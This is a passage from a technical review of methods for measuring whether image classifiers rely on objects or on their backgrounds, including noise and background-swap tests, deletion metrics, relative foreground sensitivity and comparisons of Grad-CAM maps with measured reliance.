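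The scores from early epochs may have another explanation. A barely trained network may give "duck" a probability of 0.11 and "goose" 0.10. Removing almost any region could then change the answer, so nearly all regions stay in the set and recall is high, even though the network makes little effective use of any of them. The original answer is also often wrong at that stage, but the method still looks for the regions that support it. As accuracy rises, the average includes more correct answers, and precision might rise for that reason alone. Following only the images that the network labels correctly at every checkpoint from some epoch onwards would remove this effect.

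Zhao and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 on only ten classes and compared it with the full ImageNet network on images of those classes. The ten-class network was more accurate but had lower precision and recall, and the sets it needed for a given image varied increasingly as training went on. They suggest that when a task is easy, background differences are often enough to separate the classes, so the network overfits to them.

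The explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes several things at once. A network that chooses among ten labels has fewer wrong labels to rule out than one that chooses among a thousand. It can therefore be right more often, and keep the same answer when given less of the object, even if what it learned is no worse. It is also unclear from their description whether the ten-class training set was the one used in another of their experiments, where three classes consisted of generated pictures with deliberate biases, such as coffee mugs always on a pure red background. The network in that experiment had a precision of 0.18 on unbiased pictures, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary ResNet18.

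Zhao and colleagues report that precision rises with accuracy across five finished networks. The correlation with accuracy in their table is 0.90 for precision and −0.79 for recall. Three of the five networks belong to one family, CLIP, and the two most accurate networks have the same precision, 0.72, at accuracies of 83% and 94%. A sample this small supports only the claim that the networks with more background in their evidence were also the weaker classifiers.

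None of these experiments measured a map's localization score, the classifier's accuracy and what it relied on at the same checkpoints. Choe et al. and Murtaza et al. tracked localization and accuracy, while Zhao et al. altered the images but did not score a map. Having all three measurements would help explain the decline on CUB. Energy share alongside IoU would help show whether CAM's map had narrowed to part of the bird or spread onto the background. Adding noise to the background at the localization peak and again at the last epoch would show whether the classifier had come to rely on the background more. Accuracy on ordinary test images could rise by the same amount in either case.

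## Measuring reliance by changing the image

One can test whether a classifier relies on part of an image, such as the water around a duck, by changing only that part and running the classifier again. If the answer changes, the altered part was necessary for it; otherwise, the unaltered part was sufficient.

Removing the duck and the water in turn distinguishes four kinds of classifier. In this table, 1 means that the classifier still answers "duck".

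| What the classifier needs | Duck removed | Water removed |
|---|---|---|
| The duck | 0 | 1 |
| The water | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who removes only the water cannot tell a classifier that needs the duck from one that would accept either.

### Noise, grey and new backgrounds

Adding noise to a region only partly hides it. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* does this on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with outlines of the objects. It uses the same kind of noise as Singla and Feizi's experiment, but with the object outlines as masks. Each photograph gets one version with noise on the object and one with noise on the background, and the pixels outside the noisy region are unchanged. The researchers used seven noise levels, from about 12% to 82% of the full brightness range, and drew fresh noise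 ten times at each. Because some of the content shows through, a small drop in accuracy can mean either that the region matters little or that the classifier is robust to noise.

Greying out a region replaces its pixels with one flat colour, which removes its texture and colour but can leave its shape. A greyed-out duck is still a duck-shaped patch on the water, so a correct classification doesn't prove that the water alone was enough. Covering the duck with a rectangle hides its outline but also some of the water.

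Researchers swap backgrounds by cutting the object out and pasting it onto another photograph. The object's pixels stay the same, and in careful designs its size and position do too. But the new background can add evidence for a different class. If the prediction changes from "duck" to "hen" when a duck is pasted onto a farmyard, the classifier may have relied on the water that was removed, or the farmyard may have caused the error.

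### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests change pixels in order of their score in the score map, highest first. A deletion test removes the pixels and records the class probability after each step. If the probability falls rapidly, the top-ranked pixels are necessary. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels, and a rapid rise in the probability means that the top-ranked pixels are sufficient.

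Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examine a common summary of deletion tests, the area over the perturbation curve. With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ of $L$ deletions, the value for one image is

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big],$$

and the reported score is the average over images. If the probability of "duck" starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 over three deletions, the AOPC is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8)/4, or 0.475. One can also delete the lowest-ranked pixels first. A good map should then give a small AOPC, because the pixels that remain are the important ones.

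Suppose a classifier can recognize a duck from either the duck itself or the water around it, and a map marks only the duck. The map scores badly when the duck is deleted first, because the classifier's answer doesn't change, but it scores well when the duck is restored first, because the answer returns immediately. Both results are correct, since the duck is sufficient for the answer but not necessary.

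Neither test uses object annotations. Both measure how well the map's ranking fits the classifier, so a map that correctly ranks the water first can get an excellent score. Measuring reliance on the object requires altering the annotated region.

| Edit | Held fixed | Tests whether this is necessary | Tests whether this is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or grey on the object | Background | Object | Background |
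| Noise or grey on the background | Object | Background | Object |
| New background | Object | Old background, if the new one is neutral | Object, on the new background |
| Deletion, highest-ranked pixels first | Pixels not yet removed | Removed pixels | Remaining pixels |
| Insertion, highest-ranked pixels first | Pixels already restored | Not tested directly | Restored pixels |

### Relative foreground sensitivity

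Some networks lose little accuracy wherever the noise falls, and others lose a lot everywhere. This makes raw differences hard to compare. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), the measure introduced with RIVAL10, divides the difference by the largest one possible. With $a_{bg}$ for accuracy under background noise, $a_{fg}$ for accuracy under object noise and $m$ for their mean,

$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(m,\,1-m)}.$$

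The denominator is the largest difference possible for a given $m$, because accuracy must lie between 0 and 1. If $m$ is below 0.5, the largest difference is $2m$, reached when $a_{fg}$ is 0 and $a_{bg}$ is $2m$. If $m$ is above 0.5, it is $2(1-m)$, reached when $a_{bg}$ is 1 and $a_{fg}$ is $2m-1$.

Two hypothetical models both have $m=0.7$, so the largest possible difference is 0.6. The first has an accuracy of 0.8 under background noise and 0.6 under object noise, so its RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The second has an accuracy of 0.7 under both, so its RFS is 0.

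A classifier can have an RFS of 1 without using only the object. A model with accuracies of 1.0 and 0.4 has an RFS of 1, although it is still right on 40% of images when the object is noisy. A model with accuracies of 0.99 and 0.97 has an RFS of 0.5, higher than the first constructed model's, although the noise barely affects it. The two accuracies should therefore always accompany the ratio.

Very different models can also have an RFS of 0. For example, two models might both have an accuracy of 0.7 under each kind of noise. The first might classify 70% of images correctly under both kinds and the rest under neither. The second might classify 40% correctly under both, 30% only under background noise and 30% only under object noise. The second model depends on the object in some images and on the background in others. A version of RFS for single images, which uses the probability of the true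 class instead of accuracy, can show this difference.

### Core sensitivity and unequal test sets

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* applies the same formula to core features, the ones that are always part of the object. Core accuracy is accuracy with noise everywhere except on the core features, and spurious accuracy is accuracy with noise on the core features. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) is

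$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{acc^{(C)}-acc^{(S)}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean of the two. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way had a core accuracy of 52.0% and a spurious accuracy of 12.1%. The mean is 32.1%, so its RCS is 39.9/64.1, or about 0.62.

The paper, which Singla co-wrote, criticizes how Singla and Feizi had computed these accuracies in earlier work. There, an image counted towards core accuracy only if it had a mask for a spurious feature, and towards spurious accuracy only if it had a mask for a core feature. In ImageNet, 357 classes have at least one spurious feature and 985 have at least one core feature, so the two accuracies come from different sets of images. Suppose a classifier is right on 60% of the images in the first set and 75% in the second, and noise changes none of its answers. Its core accuracy would be 60% and its spurious accuracy 75%,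 as if it depended more on spurious features than on core ones.

The spurious masks were also less dependable. Crowd workers checked whether the masks for each feature marked the same thing across many images, and they confirmed this for 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. Core and spurious masks could overlap.

The revised procedure runs both tests on every image that has a core mask. Because the masks often miss part of the core region, it widens them by up to 30 pixels on each side and treats everything outside the widened masks as non-core. This makes the comparison fair, but the non-core region now includes background that predicts nothing, so RCS compares the object with its surroundings more than it measures spurious cues.

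Across 42 pretrained networks, RCS averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differed by 0.37 points in ordinary accuracy but by 9.23 points in core accuracy.

### Background swaps on ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a set of background swaps that researchers still use. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test images in each, and cut out the objects with a segmentation program. In Mixed-Same, each object gets a background from another image of its own class, while in Mixed-Rand the background comes from a random class.

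Cutting and pasting can itself lower accuracy, for example by leaving ragged edges. Both versions involve the same editing, so Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background by the difference in accuracy between them, which they call the background gap. The table shows five of the ten networks they report.

| Network | Original (%) | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
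| Trained on ImageNet, 67.9% accurate there | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| Trained on ImageNet, 77.6% accurate there | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, 80.0% accurate there | 96.8 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 |
| Trained on the nine classes, least accurate | 86.7 | 76.2 | 54.2 | 22.0 |
| Trained on the nine classes, most accurate | 97.6 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 13.0 |

For the network in the second row, accuracy falls by 13.9 points when the background is replaced with another of the same class, and by a further 6.0 when the background's class changes too. Comparing the original photographs with Mixed-Rand would have given 19.9 points, more than three times the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Some of the 13.9-point drop may reflect reliance on the background rather than damage from editing. The classes are broad, so a boat on a road still has a "vehicle" background, and a classifier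 that relies on the sea to recognize boats would lose accuracy in Mixed-Same too. The gap does not measure this more specific kind of reliance.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether backgrounds are sufficient for classification by covering each object's bounding box with tiles of the surrounding background. Networks trained on the nine classes classified 41.5% to 45.7% of these images correctly, compared with 11.1% by chance. Networks trained on all of ImageNet scored only 11.9% to 20.7%. The researchers investigated whether the number of classes or the amount of training data explained this difference, and found no evidence for either.

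They also report that about 35% of images require the background, meaning that the classifier was right on the original but wrong on the Mixed-Rand version. This figure needs more caution because the comparison does not use Mixed-Same as a control, so it includes errors caused by the editing as well as errors caused by the new background.

They also found that, for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. A high figure is unsurprising with so many backgrounds to try. If each of 2,000 backgrounds had an independent 0.1% chance of fooling the classifier, at least one would succeed for 86% of objects. The more telling result is that a single insect background could fool a ResNet-50 on up to 52% of non-insect objects.

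Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on Mixed-Rand images, whose backgrounds carry no information about the label. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8% across the five test versions that contain the correct object, and it scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone. This is good evidence that the test responds to reliance, because the training removed the incentive to use the background. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) extends the idea to 48 networks, covering six designs trained on four versions of the images with two random seeds each.

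### Newer networks

Newer networks still lose accuracy when the background changes. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training an image network on captioned pictures. For each method, the researchers froze the network, trained a linear classifier on its output for the original ImageNet-9 images, and tested it on the versions with swapped backgrounds. The last column of the table is the difference between the other two.

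| Training method | Loss on Mixed-Same (points) | Loss on Mixed-Rand (points) | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVLJEPA | 5.95 | 17.21 | 11.26 |
| InfoNCE | 6.57 | 18.67 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 7.03 | 18.09 | 11.06 |

LeVLJEPA has the smallest loss on both versions, which the paper presents as an advantage. SigLIP's background gap is 0.2 points better, but that difference is too small to rank them. Gaps of 11 to 12 points are near the low end of the 2020 range for networks trained on the nine classes.

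Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested 40 ImageNet classifiers with reported accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. He pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background, with each object centred and scaled to the same length. He used half of the classifiers to find the hardest pairing, the assignment of one background to each object that lowered their accuracy most. He then tested the other half on this pairing and 200 random ones. On new photographs, their average accuracy was 50.3% on the random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest.

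The 6.6 points measure how much worse one set of backgrounds is than another, not the total effect of the background. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea account for most of the difference. When Li left out those objects and backgrounds, accuracy still fell, but the fall was too uncertain to meet his criterion.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) uses a finer control. It used 23,176 composite pictures of birds to test networks trained on captioned images, changing the background either between land and water or to another scene of the same type. It then measured how far each change moved the original answer's lead. In the three networks for which it gives ratios, changing the type moved the lead 1.67, 1.56 and 1.39 times as much as changing only the scene. The type of background matters, but in the first network a change within the same type still had 60% as large an effect.

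### Objections to altered images

The most general objection is that edited images are unlike anything in the training data. A classifier that ignores water, for example, might still respond to the speckled texture of noise added over it and lose accuracy. *Core Risk Minimization* assumes that noise on a region has no effect if the model does not use the region's content, which is not strictly true.

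The best way to account for damage from editing is a control edit that causes the same damage without changing the evidence. Mixed-Same does this approximately. Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 images changed by more than eight. Six of the 20 test classifiers failed this check on the new photographs, so his result describes only the 14 that passed. The check also measures only the net change, so a classifier that gained 40 correct answers and lost 40 others would pass.

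Another reply is to retrain the network on altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Tomsett and colleagues describe one such method, RemOve And Retrain, which removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and trains a new network on what is left. But the new network may learn to use cues that the original ignored, so retraining shows how much information the remaining pixels contain rather than what the original network relied on.

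A different problem is that larger regions receive more noise in total, and, as the jacamar showed, equalizing the totals can reverse a result. The RIVAL10 researchers therefore repeated their tests with equal totals and found nearly identical trends. Equalizing also introduces a bias, because an object that fills a tenth of the picture then gets noise three times as strong per pixel as the background. The agreement between the two designs is therefore more reassuring than either result alone.

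### Objections to the fill and the metric

Results also depend on the replacement background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and a noise pattern with more coarse structure than fine. The table uses Li's measurements to show how much such choices can matter. It gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when an object moves from flat grey to a photographed background, averaged over the 20 classifiers used to choose the pairing of object and background.

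| Object | Sky | Clouds | Concrete wall | Grass | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −5.5 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −44.1 | −51.3 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −8.0 | −2.0 | −23.9 | −13.5 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.3 | −2.1 |

The measured effect of replacing an image's background can depend on the fill. Replacing the sky behind an aeroplane with grey raises accuracy by 5.5 points, whereas replacing it with a building lowers accuracy by about 46 points. For dogs, the choice of fill hardly matters. Both aeroplane results are sound, but the grey fill tests whether the classifiers need the sky, while the building tests whether other scenery can override the aeroplane. Someone who used only grey might conclude that the classifiers don't depend on the background. A report of reliance should therefore name the fill and preferably use several.

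The strength of the edit can also affect model rankings. On RIVAL10, the RFS of transformers rose with the noise level, while that of ResNets stayed roughly the same. *Core Risk Minimization* used a single noise level.

Tomsett and colleagues found that deletion metrics can also disagree with each other. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared four mapping methods with an edge detector, which ignores the network. They replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, the gradient-times-input method scored best with the average colour and SHAP scored best with random colours. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, the order roughly reversed, and the edge detector was among the best.

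The edge detector did well because it ranks large areas of uniform colour low. Replacing these areas with the average colour removes little that the network uses. Recolouring the pixels along an edge changes the edge's contrast but leaves it in place.

The metrics also ranked the methods differently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

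These results come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof only that such metrics can be unreliable. Some disagreement is also legitimate, because deleting the top-ranked pixels tests whether they are necessary, while deleting the bottom-ranked ones tests whether the rest are sufficient, so the two orders can rate the same map differently. The dependence on the fill is harder to justify, and it also affects noise and background swaps. However, those tests avoid the problem of ranking pixels because the annotation fixes the region in advance.

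### Cues that persist inside the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, claim that image classifiers keep using visual cues after the cues are removed. Their experiment removes cues from inside the network, whereas the tests in this section change the image. The claim would undermine every one of these tests if it also applied to cues removed from the image.

They run a classifier on an image $x$ and on a copy $x^{\setminus q}$ without the cue $q$, such as the background behind a bird. At layer $l$ they take the internal state for the original image, replace only the part at the cue's location with the corresponding part from the copy, and let the network finish. With $z_c$ for the raw score of the original answer and $z_c^{(l)}$ for that score after the replacement, they compute

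$$W_l=\frac{z_c(x)-z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x)-z_c(x^{\setminus q})}.$$

If the score is 10 for the original, 6 for the copy and 9 after the replacement, $W_l$ is 1/4, so the replacement undid a quarter of the cue's effect. Wang and Lu call a cue locked in once $W_l$ stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. They tested a ResNet-50 and a transformer on two sets of composite pictures, one of birds and one of cars. Between 86% and 93% of the cues became locked in, typically around 60% of the way through the network.

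Replacing the cells at the cue's original location in the middle of the network does not fully remove the cue, because information about it has already spread to cells elsewhere in the image. Editing the image itself avoids this, because the network then computes every layer from the new pixels.

Wang and Lu measure everything else against the effect of removing a cue from the image. That effect is the denominator of $W_l$, so replacing the pixels themselves gives exactly 1. They also kept only cues whose removal from the image lowered the raw score by at least 0.5, so an ordinary removal test had already detected reliance on every cue they studied.

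The method may cause some of the lock-in. A transformer has an extra token with no location, which Wang and Lu never replace. If the network computes its answer from that token, replacing other tokens after the last layer cannot change the answer, whatever the cue. The ResNet has no such token, so its results are more informative. In the bird pictures, the cue was the whole background, and the replacement covered every cell with at least a quarter of its area there. Even so, 91% of these cues became locked in, meaning that the cells over the bird were enough to preserve at least four fifths of the background's effect.

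This finding supports the earlier warning that a class activation map can place background evidence on the object. It also counts against tests that blank out part of a late feature map, since they can miss most of the reliance that editing the pixels would reveal.

Wang and Lu also compared ways to correct the classifier. Removing the background from the input raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 75.8% to 85.7%, averaged over the two networks. Their own method, which rewrites internal states before lock-in, reached 93.8%. They infer that removing a cue from the input is not equivalent to resetting its influence inside the network. However, they trained the rewriting module with the correct labels, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training.

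They also report that input removal left a residual of 0.36, where 0 means the prediction matches the one for the cue-free copy and 1 means it moved no closer. If the removal had produced the same picture as the copy, the residual would have been 0. But their copies can contain a randomly chosen new background, so the two pictures may have had different backgrounds. In that case, the residual would reflect the different backgrounds rather than a cue that survived removal.

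## Localization scores and measured reliance in the same models

Testing whether a localization score tracks reliance requires measuring both on the same networks and photographs. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* reports both measurements for 17 networks. Networks with very different relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) had similar average overlap between their Grad-CAM maps and the object. The two measurements agreed better about which classes depend on the background. Low overlap also helped identify photographs in which the background seemed to matter.

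### Seventeen networks on the same photographs

Each of the ten classes in RIVAL10, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, combines two ImageNet classes. For example, "ship" combines ocean liners and container ships. The networks include ResNets and two kinds of transformer, ViTs and DeiTs. DeiTs have the same design as ViTs but were trained on less data, with heavy random alteration of the training pictures. Adversarial training uses pictures with slight changes designed to fool the network. SimCLR trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, while CLIP uses captions.

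To make the networks comparable, the researchers froze each one and trained a new linear layer on top to choose among the ten classes. They then used about 5,000 photographs to run the noise tests described earlier. The researchers plotted RFS and map alignment but did not tabulate them, so the table here describes both in words.

| Networks | Accuracy (%) | RFS | Alignment of Grad-CAM with the object |
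|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, ordinary training | 95.5–99.4 | Far above adversarial ResNets | Similar to most |
| ResNets, adversarial training | 91.8–93.8 | Lowest of all | High |
| ResNet, SimCLR | 93.9 | Second lowest | Similar to most |
| ResNets, CLIP | 96.3 | Below ordinary ResNets | Similar to most |
| ViTs, ordinary training | 94.8–99.6 | Far above DeiTs | Generally low |
| DeiTs | 96.4–99.7 | Far below ordinary ViTs | High |
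| ViTs, CLIP | 98.4–99.2 | Below ordinary ViTs | Consistently low |

The result for adversarial training surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easily fooled by adversarial attacks. The strength of the attacks used in training made little difference. ViTs with larger patches had lower RFS than ViTs with smaller ones.

Some of these comparisons have more than one explanation. The researchers suggest that heavily altering the training images made DeiTs more sensitive to backgrounds, but ViTs were also trained on a much larger set of images. The networks also differ slightly in accuracy, and the three least accurate (the two adversarially trained ResNets and the SimCLR network) have the lowest RFS. Because every network has a new final layer, the results describe its features in an easy ten-class task, not the original classifier.

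A second intervention supports the lower end of the ranking. When the researchers replaced the whole background with grey, the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, while the transformers did well. They then trained new linear layers on the grey-background photographs, which should help if the only problem is that the original final layer wasn't trained on such pictures. Only the new layers that used the transformers' features classified these photographs without a loss of accuracy.

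### Ranking models

The adversarially trained ResNets are the clearest counterexample to the assumption that a model relies on the object when its maps overlap with it. Their maps aligned well with the object, yet these models were the most sensitive to the background relative to the object. The ordinary ViTs' maps generally aligned poorly with the object, but the models were highly sensitive to it in every class the researchers plotted. Choosing between these two groups by map alignment would therefore favor the one that depends more on the background.

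The CLIP ViTs fit the usual inference better, since their RFS and alignment were both lower than those of ordinary ViTs. The fit also depends on the noise level. At low noise, transformers sometimes had lower RFS than ResNets, which would match the ViTs' low alignment. The researchers considered this reading but did not adopt it, because the alignment results varied between metrics and had exceptions such as the DeiTs.

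They used five alignment metrics, including IoU, average precision and energy share, and none separated the models strongly. Their printed formula for IoU has a flaw, however. It divides the overlap by the sum of the two areas, $|P|+|T|$, instead of by the area of their union. This gives

$$\frac{|P\cap T|}{|P|+|T|}=\frac{\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}},$$

so a perfect match would score 0.5. If the code follows the printed formula, IoUs of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.29 and 0.38, and the models look more alike than they are. The other four metrics don't have this problem, so it cannot explain the whole result.

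Part of the explanation may be that background evidence reaches the cells over the object, as in the mixing example earlier. Grad-CAM may also suit some designs better than others. Its maps for transformers were much patchier than its maps for ResNets, which usually showed one or two compact clusters. The study used no other mapping method, and the researchers acknowledge that another might have agreed better with the noise tests.

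The choice of mapping method can greatly change the localization score for a single network. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* describes an object detector trained on a collection in which 70% of the images had a square marker just outside the object's box. The paper reports that the detector came to rely on both the object and the marker. For a picture of an aeroplane, the Grad-CAM++ and D-RISE maps highlighted only the marker, while the SSGrad-CAM++ map covered almost the entire box. An energy share would be close to zero for Grad-CAM++ and D-RISE and high for SSGrad-CAM++, although the detector and its reliance on the marker are the same. This comparison covers only one picture.

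In at least one case, better alignment and greater reliance on the object went together. *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images, trained with a reward for maps that align with the relevant region. After this training, noise on the foreground lowered the model's accuracy more than it had before, and noise on the background lowered it less. But comparing one model before and after training that targeted its maps is easier than ranking networks that differ in design, data and training method.

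Average overlap is therefore an unsafe way to rank models by reliance, especially models trained in different ways. The RIVAL10 experiment shows that such rankings can fail badly among accurate networks, and that the failure can't be detected from the maps alone. The experiment covers only ten dissimilar classes and one mapping method, so it can't show that such rankings always fail.

### Ranking classes

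How well the maps aligned with the object varied much more between classes than between models. In several networks of roughly equal size, noise on the background often hurt recognition of ships and birds more than noise on the object did. (One sentence in the paper names cats instead of birds, but the figure and the later discussion name birds.) The contrast between classes was weaker in the DeiTs and ordinary ViTs. Ships and birds also scored low on most of the alignment metrics, which is consistent with the noise tests.

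Object size could produce some of this agreement. Suppose a classifier relies equally on every pixel and its map is uniform. A small object then gets a lower energy share than a large one, and noise on it disturbs less of the evidence, so its RFS is lower too. Classes with small objects would therefore score lower on both localization and measured reliance, even though the classifier treats objects and backgrounds alike in every class.

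Ships and birds seem to have been relatively small in these photographs. They scored well on one of the five metrics, the share of the object covered by the map's strongest pixels, and the researchers attribute this to the metric's bias towards small objects. But size probably explains only part of the differences between classes. In the repeat with equal total noise, which should make small objects look more important, those differences shrank slightly but remained substantial.

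A different kind of test also shows large differences between classes. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used the fact that a transformer can run with some of its patches missing. They divided each image into 196 patches, removed one patch at a time, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class:

$$\Delta_k=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{-k}),$$

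where $x_{-k}$ is the image without patch $k$. Nothing replaces the missing patch, so the test avoids the choice between grey, noise and other fills. Kang and colleagues then compared the patches outside the annotated box with those inside it. One of their scores divides the average influence outside by the average inside, and the other divides the highest influence outside by the highest inside. Values above 1 mean that the patches outside matter more by that measure.

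Kang and colleagues' three networks have the same design but were trained differently. One learned from labels, one (DINO) learned without labels by matching the outputs of a second copy of itself, and one (MAE) learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Kang and colleagues excluded the 11,221 ImageNet validation images whose boxes covered more than 160 patches. All three networks classified 26,317 of the remaining images correctly. The maximum ratio on those images averaged 0.64 for the network trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE.

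The differences between classes were far larger. The same three classes had the highest ratios in every network:

| Class | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | 4.99 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| Puck | 3.84 | 3.26 | 3.09 |
| Ping-pong ball | 3.35 | 4.83 | 3.18 |

These objects are small, and some target objects in ImageNet occupy only one patch. The annotation also affects what counts as context. ImageNet has separate classes for space bars and typewriter keyboards, whose photographs can be nearly identical, and a box around the space bar excludes the rest of the keyboard. A classifier that uses the other keys therefore counts as relying on context, but this is less worrying than relying on a watermark, which Kang and colleagues also found among the influential patches.

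A localization score is thus a reasonable first guide for ranking classes within one network, provided that one compares objects of similar size and checks what the boxes include. It may work better for ranking classes than for ranking models because the network and the mapping method stay the same from class to class. A systematic error in the maps would affect all the classes and partly cancel out when they are compared.

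### Finding suspect images

The RIVAL10 researchers measured alignment in each photograph by subtracting the average map value on the background from the average on the object. (The printed formula divides the averages, but the text describes a difference.) The photographs with the lowest alignment showed what the networks might be using in place of the object. The maps for ships fell on water and coastlines, and those for birds on twigs, branches and bird feeders. Some of these photographs were also misclassified, as one might expect if the networks had learned to recognize the surroundings.

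The noise tests had already flagged ships and birds, so the suspicion has independent support at the class level. But the researchers chose this metric because it gave the most interesting failures, and they present selected examples. They do not report how often the classification of a low-scoring photograph depended on the background, and they did not examine whether the classification of high-scoring photographs did too.

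In a broader test on individual images, Kang and colleagues recomputed their two ratios with Grad-CAM maps and with attention maps in place of the measured influence of each patch. An attention map shows how much weight a transformer gives to each patch when it combines information. The table gives the correlation between the recomputed and original ratios on the correctly classified images.

| Map and ratio | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
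|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, average ratio | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM, maximum ratio | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Attention, average ratio | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Attention, maximum ratio | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Grad-CAM provides almost no information about the average ratio in these networks. Attention tracks influence well in DINO but poorly in the other two, so a map that tracks influence in one network may not do so in another with the same design.

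The low correlations may not hold for ResNets, where Grad-CAM's maps are less patchy. They may also understate how closely the rankings of images agree, because a ratio becomes very large when the influence inside the box is close to zero, and a few such images can dominate an ordinary correlation.

Removing one patch at a time tends to make large objects look less important than small, isolated cues. Suppose a duck's head covers two patches, and either is enough for the answer "duck". Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get an influence of zero, even though the classifier may depend entirely on the head. Consistent with this, the average ratio for the network trained with labels rose from 0.37 for boxes of up to 40 patches to 0.64 for boxes of 121 to 160.

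An average ratio below 1 also doesn't mean that the object matters more in total. If a box covers 40 of the 196 patches and the ratio is 0.37, the combined influence of the 156 patches outside is $0.37\times156/40$, or 1.4 times that of the patches inside. The energy share inside the box would then be only 0.41.

To check their scores against another intervention, Kang and colleagues used Singla and Feizi's masks to add noise separately to the core regions and to the rest of the image in 4,375 images from 20 classes. They divided the loss of confidence from noise outside the core by the loss from noise inside it, then tested whether this ratio and the patch ratio fell on the same side of 1.

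| Patch ratio | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 59.5% agree | 79.5% agree | 65.8% agree |
| Maximum | 62.9% agree | 77.3% agree | 67.0% agree |

The percentages alone do not establish that the two methods are broadly consistent, as Kang and colleagues describe them. If each method independently placed 80% of images at or below 1, they would agree on 68% by chance. Without the separate shares for each method, we cannot tell how much of the agreement exceeds chance. The two interventions also disagree on a fifth to two fifths of the images, so no map could match both closely.

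A low localization score is therefore a good reason to look at an image and alter its background, but it does not establish that the classifier used the background. A high score is not a reason to skip the test. For a large collection, one could alter the backgrounds of the lowest-scoring images and of a random sample of the rest, then compare how often the classifier relied on the background in each group.

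### Maps of parts and single units

RIVAL10 also has outlines for attributes such as wheels, horns and floppy ears. The researchers used these outlines to study single units in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each combination of class and attribute, they took the ten training photographs that activated each unit most and chose the unit whose Grad-CAM maps best matched the attribute. For dogs' ears, the chosen unit's maps also matched the attribute in test photographs, with IoUs mostly above 0.5.

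How strongly the unit responded had little relation to how well its map matched the floppy ears. When the researchers repeated the search without restricting it to one class, the chosen units' maps still looked reasonable, but their activations did not separate photographs with the attribute from those without it. A unit's map can therefore fall on the ears even when its activation is a poor guide to whether ears are present.

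Greying out a single attribute usually lowered the networks' accuracy by less than 1%, and the largest average drop was about 3.5%, in the CLIP ResNets. The researchers infer that attributes people find informative are not very important to these classifiers. It is safer to conclude only that the classifiers rarely need any one attribute. They may still use several that can substitute for one another, and greying out an ear can leave its outline visible.

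### Attention as a substitute for boxes

Because boxes take a lot of work to draw, Kang and colleagues also tried using attention to pick out the object's patches. They took the 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 patches with the most attention, treated them as the inside of the box, and recalculated the ratios from the measured influences. The average ratio correlated fairly well with the version based on real boxes, at 0.67 to 0.84 across the networks and both groups of images. The correlation for the maximum ratio was much weaker, at 0.20 to 0.57.

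These are the best results across the different numbers of patches, and choosing the best requires the real boxes. A more serious problem is that if a classifier relies on water and its attention falls on the water, this procedure treats the water as the object. The influential patches are then inside the supposed object, so the ratio looks reassuring. Attention can replace a box only where we already have reason to believe that it falls on the object and not on a spurious cue.

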